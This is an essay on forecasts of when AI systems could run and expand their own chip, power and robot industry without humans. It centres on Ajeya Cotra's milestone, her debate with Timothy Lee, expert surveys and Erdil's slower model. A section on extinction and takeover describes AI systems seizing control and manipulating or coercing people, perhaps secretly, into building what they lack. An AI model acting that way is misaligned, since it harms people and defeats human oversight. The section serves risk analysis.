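# When Will AI Systems No Longer Need Humans? Forecasts and the Dispute over Robots, Tacit Knowledge and Incentives

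## What it would mean for AI not to need humans

AI would be self-sufficient if AI systems, together with the machines they control, could keep themselves running and growing without any human labour. No such system exists today. People mine the materials, build and repair the chip factories, run the power stations and staff the data centres that every AI model depends on. Forecasts of when AI might become self-sufficient range from within a few years to never.

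Ajeya Cotra's test in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) is whether AI systems could keep the power on, repair their machines and make more copies of themselves if every human died tomorrow. Cotra, who works at METR, an independent group that assesses the risks of AI, wanted a milestone concrete enough for two forecasters to tell whether they disagreed.

Cotra's definition covers a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them: the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Together they count as self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died. By "indefinitely" she means until growth reaches hard physical limits, whether in space or at the number of AI systems the Earth can support. She expects that the AI systems would quickly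 design more capable successors, but she does not require this because she wants a minimal threshold.

The definition depends on deployment as well as capability. An AI system might be able to run every part of this industry and still fail the test because nobody had put it in charge of enough machinery. In Cotra's example, if people were still building and maintaining the power plants themselves when they all died, the AI systems might struggle to make robots quickly enough to keep the grid going, though she grants that they might find a creative way around this. Cotra acknowledges that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had earlier proposed a similar test for artificial general intelligence. In the version that Coinlive reported, Buterin asked whether an AI with a robot body could carry on civilization alone if all humans disappeared. Much of the later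 dispute over dates stems from the fact that this version assumes the AI already has a body, while Cotra's doesn't.

She calls the milestone's dependence on deployment a feature. Once AI systems can handle every part of their own production, she expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-making equipment to race to let them, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a lag of decades has a substantive disagreement with her about the future, which the milestone makes explicit. The drawback is that a forecast of self-sufficient AI combines a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do with a forecast of what firms will do with them, so two people can arrive at the same date for quite different reasons.

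The more familiar target is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra tries to avoid the term. Shortly before she wrote, the policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met that definition. She disagreed because the model could not do some useful things that people can, such as managing a vending machine at a profit, but she did not find the dispute very interesting. People with wildly different expectations can accept the same definition when it contains phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all". Their differences are harder to overlook when the question is whether machines would survive for centuries after a plague killed everyone in early 2036. Cotra suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her answer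 crazy.

### Survival and growth

Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything that sustains them. On hardware like today's, Cotra pictures swarms of robots looking after the power infrastructure and the buildings that house the chips. Replacement makes this hard, because any stock of spare parts eventually runs out and more have to be made. The AI systems would therefore need a good deal of working industry even if they never expanded.

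Growing their population would require more of the AI systems. At first they could make room for extra copies by improving their software, for instance by distilling themselves into smaller models that do the same work on less hardware. Cotra expects such gains to run out, after which more copies would require more chips. Robots would have to extract very pure quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines (which print the patterns with light), put up giant buildings to hold the finished chips, and build new power sources to run them. As the population grew a thousandfold or more, the AI systems would have to replace exhausted raw materials and energy sources, cope with heat and pollution from their factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra concludes that they would need to discover new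 science, eventually going far beyond what humans know. She imagines that the hardware might end up as microscopic machines, something like bacteria, that copy themselves within hours out of carbon and oxygen.

Requiring an AI population to grow as well as survive is demanding for a "minimal" threshold. A population that held steady at its present size for a few centuries would fail the definition, even if it had long outlived humanity. The survival requirement mostly captures whether AI could do without people, and the growth requirement makes the threshold somewhat stricter than that question needs. The difference may be small in practice, since machines that can replace every worn-out part of their own industry can probably build a second copy of it.

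### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere and AI systems do most of the research, but people still do odd jobs and nobody is sure whether the machines could manage without them. Her *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, April 2026) provides a finer scale than a yes-or-no test of self-sufficiency. For any sector of the economy, the scale measures how much output would fall if the humans disappeared from it.

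So far, the loss in production from removing people has always been 100%. Farmers have far better machines than their ancestors had in the year 1000, yet if people stopped working, the combine harvesters would sit in the fields and everyone would starve. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which this loss is smaller than 100%, when machines alone can just barely produce something. The loss from removing the machines is a separate quantity. Farmers who went back to medieval methods would probably lose well over 90% of their yields, but tractors are still nowhere near adequacy. The two losses can add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

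The next threshold in the same post on Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence is parity, the first point at which removing the AI systems would slow a sector down more than removing all the humans. People might still be better at many important subtasks, and losing them would still hurt the sector. The threshold after parity is supremacy, where removing the humans raises output, as it already does in chess. A person paired with a chess program can draw against another program by accepting every move their own program proposes, but the person contributes nothing, so anyone who wanted the most wins per dollar would leave the human out.

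Applying parity to chip-making requires specifying which machines the comparison removes. A chip factory without machines produces nothing, and neither does today's factory without humans, so if the comparison removed every machine, the factory would reach parity as soon as it could produce anything on its own. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about progress in software engineering from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a usable baseline. It counts a field as having reached parity when firing all its human workers would be better than going back to the AI of 2020. By that definition, the factory keeps its lithography equipment and loses only the recent AI, so AI systems without humans would have to outperform a human workforce that already had excellent tools.

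Cotra applies the scale to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the rest. She uses "AI production" to mean everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, chip factories, equipment makers and power plants. Each sector has three thresholds, which makes six milestones in total.

In April she thought AI systems were very close to adequacy in AI research, but probably not there yet. She guessed that if giant teams of AI agents had to replace every researcher, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing a lot of bad code might still advance the field a little over some years. Nobody would find out, because no company would hand its research over to systems that were only barely adequate. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of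 years later, and supremacy within another year.

Progress since then has been faster than that. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Cotra, who took no part in the investigation, reads the report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Lifland,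 Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), now expect that some time in 2027 a company would rather fire its human researchers and keep its automated ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI, which would be very nearly parity in AI research.

The speed-up alone does not show whether research has reached any of the thresholds. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's numbers that progress is about 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. If so, losing the AI would slow Anthropic's progress by roughly two fifths. For parity, losing the researchers would have to slow it by less than that, but a speed-up that people and AI systems achieved together does not show how much progress would slow without the people.

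AI is much further from parity in AI production, but Cotra thinks this could come soon after parity in AI research. Her reason, given in Planned Obsolescence, is that AI systems produced by automated research would learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than current systems need. Those skills include operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and semiconductor manufacturing. The remaining work would mainly be to install AI in enough places and build enough robots and other moving machinery for it to operate. According to Redwood Research, her medians in the spring were early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production.

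Self-sufficient AI sits near the low end of this scale. A production stack that has just reached adequacy can produce some chips and some power without people. If it can also keep doing so and grow, it passes the January test. A stack that ran for a year on stored parts and then stopped would be adequate for that year but not self-sufficient. Supremacy in AI production is much further up the scale. At that point, in Cotra's account, humans would be worse than useless for any goal defined by its physical outcome, every country would rely on an entirely automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

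### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has reported for years on self-driving cars and delivery robots. He and Cotra argued on Twitter about when fully autonomous AI would arrive, and in 2026 they continued the argument in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation led by Clara Collier for the magazine Asterisk. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could very well come sooner. Lee puts the chance that it arrives within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

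Cotra and Lee are closer on software than one would guess from these numbers. By Cotra's account, Lee said he would not be surprised if AI systems had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He doubts that they would have enough robot bodies to work with. The disagreement has four main parts.

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their control software is weak, whereas Lee thinks the hardware, above all the hand, falls far short of a human body. Lee allows ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots, while Cotra would extrapolate from yearly production once it was clearly doubling. Lee fears that much tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers use but have never written down, would vanish with the workers. Cotra answers that AI systems will either have trained on it already or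 be able to rediscover it by experiment. Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, while Cotra expects the demand for AI chips to make it worth paying to fully automate their production.

Lee argues mostly from track record. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, although as far as he can tell they needed no major breakthrough. One such case is not enough to predict a date, and it involves a low-margin business with none of the money now going into AI. But it shows that a machine can work well for years without spreading very far, and that delay matters if the definition of AI not needing humans includes deployment.

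### Extinction and takeover

Cotra works on whether AI systems could take over the world, and the milestone bears directly on the most extreme form of that worry, human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they could run their own power plants and chip factories would also end themselves. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, identified the same condition when they examined nuclear war, pandemics and malicious geoengineering as possible routes to extinction. According to The Sociable, their report says that on any of these routes an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, a connection to the key computer systems that control physical equipment, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. A RAND scientist argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that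 meeting such demands would not be easy.

Needing humans would not physically prevent an AI system from destroying them. It would have a reason to hold back only if its goals required it to survive and it recognized that its robots could not yet replace people. If both conditions hold, the self-sufficiency milestone is a useful check on other forecasts. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that in September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anyone who shares that estimate and expects both conditions to hold has to give self-sufficient AI at least as high a chance of arriving in the same decade.

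Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly seize and keep control of the world while they still depended on humans for key physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret, as a misaligned system does in the scenario AI 2027. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to RAND, adds that an AI that had already escaped human control could take as long as it liked over its next steps.

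In the lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, as humans are now, and no person can stop them. The definition does not mention extinction. Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years, though he says he has no quantitative model to derive a number from. Someone could accept both his warning and Lee's fifty-year median, because people can go on mining and repairing for whoever is in charge. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes one such arrangement, in which superintelligent systems coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more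 before robots could replace the workers, and hopes people would refuse to accept it.

For this reason, Cotra calls self-sufficient AI "a pretty late milestone" in her debate with Lee and expects weaker versions to matter more for policy. These versions could differ in how many living people the AI systems still need, and in whether those people must be experts or could simply follow instructions. She also thinks the idea is useful in the very near term, because a current model that tried to take over would have to reduce its dependence on people step by step, and developers could watch for those steps.

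## Reading the published forecasts side by side

Published dates for advanced AI run from 2027 to the end of this century, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. Most quote a median, the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time until the median date.

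Two recent surveys produced very different forecasts. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, 22.3% said it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a survey that used a much stricter milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, says the researchers answered in December 2024 and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that milestone by 2042. The surveys also differ in size, participants and date, so the definitions can't account for the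 whole gap.

How much physical work a milestone covers matters a great deal for self-sufficient AI. The milestones in these forecasts require little or none, so any of them could arrive while people still did all the mining. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives dates for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone requires no robots. In April, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record at forecasting), defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question about the "first general AI system" on the public forecasting site Metaculus includes one manual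 task, assembling a model car.

Milestones also differ in whether the AI must be doing the work or only able to do it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives separate estimates for the two. He puts a 50% chance on AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and his median estimate is that it will take another ten years before AI actually does half of them. He notes that personal computers took about twenty years to spread after they had become invaluable for most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster. Cotra expects a lag of no more than a couple of years in the industries that produce AI. The AI Impacts surveys cover only ability, with instructions to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

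The standard of performance can make AI Impacts' milestone harder to reach than Cotra's. A robot that repairs power lines slowly and at very high cost would count towards Cotra's self-sufficient AI, but it would fail AI Impacts' test, which demands better and cheaper work than a human's. AI Impacts' milestone is easier in another respect, so either could come first.

Finally, some medians are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median chance of that was 80%. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, and the date by which AGI is 50% likely would be some years later. Lee's fifty years, by contrast, already includes his 10 or 20% chance that self-sufficient AI never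 arrives.

The panel also forecasts whether most of its own members will agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from forecasting whether AGI will exist. Similarly, panelists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI was progressing rapidly. The institute at first reported their answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the difference.

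| Who | When stated | Milestone | Physical work included? | Median or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo; Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | No | Mid-2028; mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Late 2026 | Company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI | No | Some time in 2027 |
| Cotra | April 2026 | Adequacy in AI research | No | Within a couple of years |
| Cotra, as given by Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | Parity in AI research | No | Early 2030 |
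| Cotra | April 2026 | Supremacy in AI research | No | Within a year of parity |
| Cotra, as given by Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | Parity in AI production | Yes | Mid-2032 |
| Cotra | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Yes, and already deployed | More likely than not within ten years |
| Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Yes, and already deployed | Fifty years; under 10% within twenty; 10–20% never |
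| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | A little | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI in mainly non-physical occupations | No | 2050 (experts); 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | No | About twenty years; 30% within ten |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply | Yes, ability only | 2042 |
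| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes, ability only | 2098 |

Subtracting one row from another makes most sense when both rows come from the same forecaster. Cotra's median dates for parity in AI research and parity in AI production are about two and a half years apart. Lee accepts that AI could have the cognitive abilities within ten years, so his median of fifty years implies that the physical side could add about forty years. Subtracting one forecaster's date from another's can give a meaningless result, because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date for mainly non-physical occupations than AI Impacts' respondents gave for every task, including physical ones.

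Cotra's own forecasts don't fit together perfectly either. Self-sufficient AI should come before parity in AI production, so her median of mid-2032 for parity suggests self-sufficiency by about the same time. Yet in the debate with Lee she called her estimate a "10-year 50% forecast", which points to 2036, about four years later. Ten years may just be a round number, or she may think that running indefinitely will take much longer to achieve than parity.

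The rows about software are going out of date fastest. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Tentative extrapolations in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028. The same paper notes that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. AI writing a large share of the code doesn't show that research would continue without human staff, but it makes Cotra's forecast of early 2030 for parity in research look late. It has much less bearing on her date for production.

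### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has run its survey of researchers four times and has asked about the end of human labour in two ways. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about the full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, but the researchers' combined forecasts for the two events are generations apart.

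| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts' first report on the 2022 survey gave 2059 for "every task". The last row comes from the edition published in September 2026. The gap has narrowed since 2022 but is still 56 years.

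Each respondent saw only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, so the disagreement is mostly between different groups of respondents rather than between answers from the same person. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. The wording, or something that came before the question, must have moved the answers a long way.

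Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They point to two differences between the questions besides the words "task" and "occupation". Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then thought of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated, and dated that too, before they reached the question about all occupations. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

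A similar difference seems to separate Lee from Cotra. When they discuss how many people an AI civilisation would still need, Lee thinks of loggers and of workers who climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to take over many such tasks together, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Picturing particular jobs can reveal real obstacles, but it can also lead a forecaster to treat each as a separate problem when one advance might solve many. For self-sufficient AI, I would give more weight to the question about occupations, because a few jobs that machines could not do might stop the whole system. That is a reason to take 2098 seriously alongside 2042, though neither date is a forecast of self-sufficiency.

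Newspapers and researchers have mostly quoted the earlier date, the one for tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, found that the dates for tasks had received far more coverage than those for occupations, and it combines the two questions into a single estimate. In AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the organisers admitted that they had biased their headline figure by leaving out the answers about occupations.

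Another change of wording had a smaller but still large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for probabilities at fixed years and the other half for years at fixed probabilities. For machines doing every task, the first group's answers reached a 50% chance after 34 years and the second group's after only 17. A forecaster who says "ten years" when asked for a median might well give less than 50% when asked for the probability within ten years.

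Even a perfectly worded survey reflects only the opinions of those who reply. For the latest edition, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of recipients answered. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published and predate most of the progress in automated coding.

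### Erdil's case for slower progress

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that it would probably take about twenty years to automate all remote work, meaning every job a person can do from home. He gave a 30% chance that it would take less than ten. He thought this forecast was aggressive by the general public's standards, but it was far slower than most people in AI expected.

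He starts from wages and revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. Remote-capable jobs in the United States pay about $7.4 trillion a year. He scales this up to roughly $20 trillion for the world, allowing for countries that have fewer such jobs. He then estimates that the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that run AI, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at a constant percentage rate.

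Erdil expects growth to slow before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom. In his preferred forecast for AI, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. Starting from one doubling a year, seven doublings would take seven years without a slowdown. With his slowdown, each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before, and all seven take about 26 years. The forecast is evidently very sensitive to the size of the slowdown, which nobody can measure in advance, though Erdil argues that any reasonable value gives a date well over ten years away.

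A second argument concerns computing power. Erdil expects that AI will at first need at least as much of it as the brains of the people it replaces. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents had recently begun to do. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things evolution has made easy for humans are hard for computers. By his estimates, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips had roughly one two-thousandth of the computing power of all human brains at the end of 2024. If current price trends continue, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the brains' total twenty years from now.

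Many people with shorter timelines expect AI to automate its own research first and then improve so quickly that these trends no longer matter. Erdil doubts this because he thinks AI research is about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that better software also depends on experiments, which use scarce chips. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

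Parts of Erdil's argument have held up better than others. The slowdown he expected in Nvidia's revenue had not arrived by the quarter to July 2026, when revenue was 106% higher than a year before, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026). A commenter on his post objected that Nvidia's sales measure inputs to AI rather than its output, and spending on chips could indeed grow faster than the work they do. The coding in AI research, at least, has also turned out to be easier to automate than his argument suggested. But his point about experiments still holds, since METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as a year ago is far short of ten times.

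Anyone who accepts Erdil's median will find Cotra's ten-year forecast hard to believe, because she expects machines to handle the physical work as well. But Erdil's argument supports Lee less than it might seem to. Erdil thinks that once AI has automated much of the economy, the extra output will go into more chips and factories, and growth could become explosive. If so, self-sufficient AI might follow the automation of remote work fairly quickly. Someone could therefore share all of Erdil's doubts about the next decade and still expect self-sufficient AI in far less than fifty years.

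### How the chance is spread over the years

A median says nothing about how the chance is spread over the years before and after it. The simplest assumption is that, as long as the event has not happened, its chance of happening in the next year stays the same. With a median of ten years, the chance that it has happened within *t* years is then

1 − 2^(−*t*/10)

A constant annual chance that reaches 50% within ten years gives about 6.7% in the first year, 29% within five years and 75% within twenty. Cotra's forecast can't quite fit this pattern, because it would mean a 6.7% chance of self-sufficient AI in the coming year, when people still do most of the physical work. Most of her probability must lie later in the decade, which matches the order of events she expects, with automated research first and then production.

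Lee's numbers are further from a constant chance. Suppose there is a 15% chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives, in the middle of his range, and that the remaining 85% follows a constant rate *r*:

0.85 × (1 − e^(−*rt*))

*r* has to be about 1.8% a year for this to reach 50% after fifty years, and the chance within twenty years is then 25%. Setting the chance of "never" at 10% or 20% hardly changes the result. Lee, however, puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10%, and calls twenty years the earliest date that sounds plausible to him. On average, he therefore assigns at most half a percentage point to each of the next twenty years and at least 1.3 points to each of the thirty after that.

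This shape is reasonable for someone who thinks several slow steps must happen in sequence. For example, nobody can build a billion robots before there is a good one to copy. The shape also means Lee's view can't rest only on a general feeling that physical things take time, since that could equally justify a small chance every year from now on. He needs reasons to think the necessary steps can't all happen within twenty years, however hard people push.

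Waiting to see whether AI becomes self-sufficient could be a slow way to settle the debate. Suppose a reader gives Cotra and Lee equal credence today, and ten years pass without self-sufficient AI. The chance of that was about one half on Cotra's forecast and more than nine tenths on Lee's, so the reader should then favour Lee by only about two to one. The reader could learn more, and sooner, from progress in robots and in the factories that make AI hardware.

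### The record so far

Most forecasts of human-level AI are for dates that have not yet arrived, so their track record consists largely of revisions. The best-known revisions have been towards earlier dates. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 at the end of 2024. About eight years of that drop came by the 2022 survey, and the other nineteen came in the two years after it. The expected date moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT appeared. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary. She now gives at least even odds by 2036 to machines that need no human labour at all. The two milestones differ, but her expected dates have moved many years earlier.

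Forecasts for specific tasks and jobs, however, have often moved later. Grace and colleagues report that, of the 18 individual tasks AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, 15 had later expected dates in 2023. The expected dates were also later for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but earlier for AI researchers. A later forecast does not prove an earlier one wrong, and most of the 2023 respondents had not answered in 2016. Still, the split between AI research and the three more physical jobs is what we would expect if forecasters had been underestimating software and overestimating machines in the physical world.

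The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions within about a year. Kokotajlo estimated that events after the publication of AI 2027, his group's scenario, had gone roughly 65% as fast as the scenario described. By April 2026 he also thought that his more cautious forecast from the beginning of the year had been too slow, and he moved his median date for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. One reason was that he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI can complete with a given reliability. He also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

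Lee's examples of forecasts for machines that work in the physical world were all too early. One was his own prediction about delivery robots. He also recalls that the software of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. That made 99.99% seem close, but the time needed to get there turned out to be very hard to predict, and Waymo will still need years to replace most taxis. Lee sees this as a reason to expect delays with robots in general. In her debate with Lee, Cotra suggests that the main obstacle for driverless cars was their ability to think, not the cars themselves. If she is right, their slow progress is weaker evidence about the next decade, because that ability is now improving faster than any other part of a robot.

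## Counting the human work that AI depends on

Neither Cotra nor Lee had a count of the people AI needs now when they debated how long it would need humans. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She suggested a research project to map the whole AI production stack, showing how many workers, machines and power plants keep millions of AI systems running and how much of the work people still do. If her ten-year forecast is right, repeated counts over the next few years should show machines taking over more of the tasks.

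### An inventory of the stack

The obvious way to start is to follow a chip from the mine to the data centre and list the work at every stage.

| Stage | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Dig, crush, haul and heat the material | Plan the digging, operate or supervise vehicles, clear blockages, repair equipment |
| Wafers, chemicals and gases | Run continuous processes | Check purity, handle deliveries, repair the plant |
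| Chip-making equipment | Cut and polish parts very precisely | Assemble, align, install and repair the machines |
| Chip factory | Carry wafers, print and etch patterns, measure results | Diagnose faults, change settings, repair machines, develop new processes |
| Data centre | Allocate computing jobs, control the cooling | Install equipment, replace failed parts, repair cooling and wiring |
| Power supply | Generate electricity, balance supply and demand | Inspect, refuel and repair power plants and lines |
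| Construction and transport | Lift, dig and carry, mostly with a human operator | Drive, connect pipes and cables, repair vehicles |

Every row includes repair. Machines do most of the repetitive work, and people deal with whatever breaks, jams or arrives in an unexpected condition. An inventory of ordinary production alone would make the stack look much closer to running without people than it is.

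TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, expects the first three factories at its new Arizona site to employ 6,000 people directly and to create tens of thousands of other jobs in construction and at suppliers. According to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025), the first factory already had 3,000 workers, so the second and third would add only about 1,500 each, presumably because the three can share some staff. A local economic analysis from 2024 put the investment in all three at $65 billion. That is nearly $11 million for each direct job, so machines must be doing most of the production.

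The remaining jobs vary widely in skill. TSMC's advertisement for work in its Arizona factory, *Manufacturing Specialist*, requires no experience and promises full training. The company also recruits for finance, human resources and supply chain, which are largely desk jobs, and AI might not need a robot to do them. Lee guesses that machines already handle most of the routine tasks inside chip factories and that people stay partly because the machines sometimes need fixing. If so, TSMC finds it worthwhile to employ 6,000 people but may need considerably fewer to run the factories.

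TSMC had 83,825 employees, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. That is less than 0.3% of 30 million, a round number within Cotra's range for the workers AI depends on. If her guess is roughly right, almost all of them work elsewhere, in mines, power companies, parts factories, ports and building sites. Fully automating the chip factories would hardly reduce the count, though it would replace some of the people whose skills are hardest to find.

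Some of the workplaces AI depends on also serve other customers. TSMC's chips go into more than 12,000 products, including phones and cars, and power stations supply homes as well as data centres. Cotra wants to know how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AI systems. For that purpose, a power station's whole crew counts even if only a tenth of its electricity goes to data centres, because it can't run with a tenth of its operators. Counting workers in proportion to the share of output AI uses, as an accountant would, gives too low a number.

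Any list of stages will leave people out, because every supplier has its own suppliers. Economists handle this with input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. In the United States, the Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy and from whom, and the latest full tables cover 402 industries in 2017. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the American tables to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, and the same tables could help count the workers behind AI.

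Suppose *d* lists what AI companies buy in a year, such as chips, electricity and buildings, and the table *A* gives the inputs that each industry needs per dollar of its output. Total output *x* has to cover these purchases and everything that the industries use up in supplying them:

*x* = *Ax* + *d*, so *x* = (*I* − *A*)^(−1) *d*

*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. In an economy with two industries, for example, making a dollar's worth of chips might take 20 cents of electricity, and making a dollar's worth of electricity might take 10 cents of chips. Delivering $100 of chips then requires producing about $102 of chips and $20 of electricity, because the power company needs chips too. Multiplying each industry's total output by its workers per dollar of output and adding the results gives the total workforce, including workers at the suppliers' suppliers.

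The method has a good record for questions of this kind. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed it in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Counting AI's workforce would be harder because each national table covers only one country, so someone would have to combine the tables of many countries, including Taiwan. The tables would also need to include replacements for worn-out equipment, which firms buy only every few years.

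Even a perfect count in dollars or workers would be a poor guide to what is essential to AI. By Binder's figures, mining is only about 1% of output, but every other industry in the stack would eventually stop without it.

### Closure

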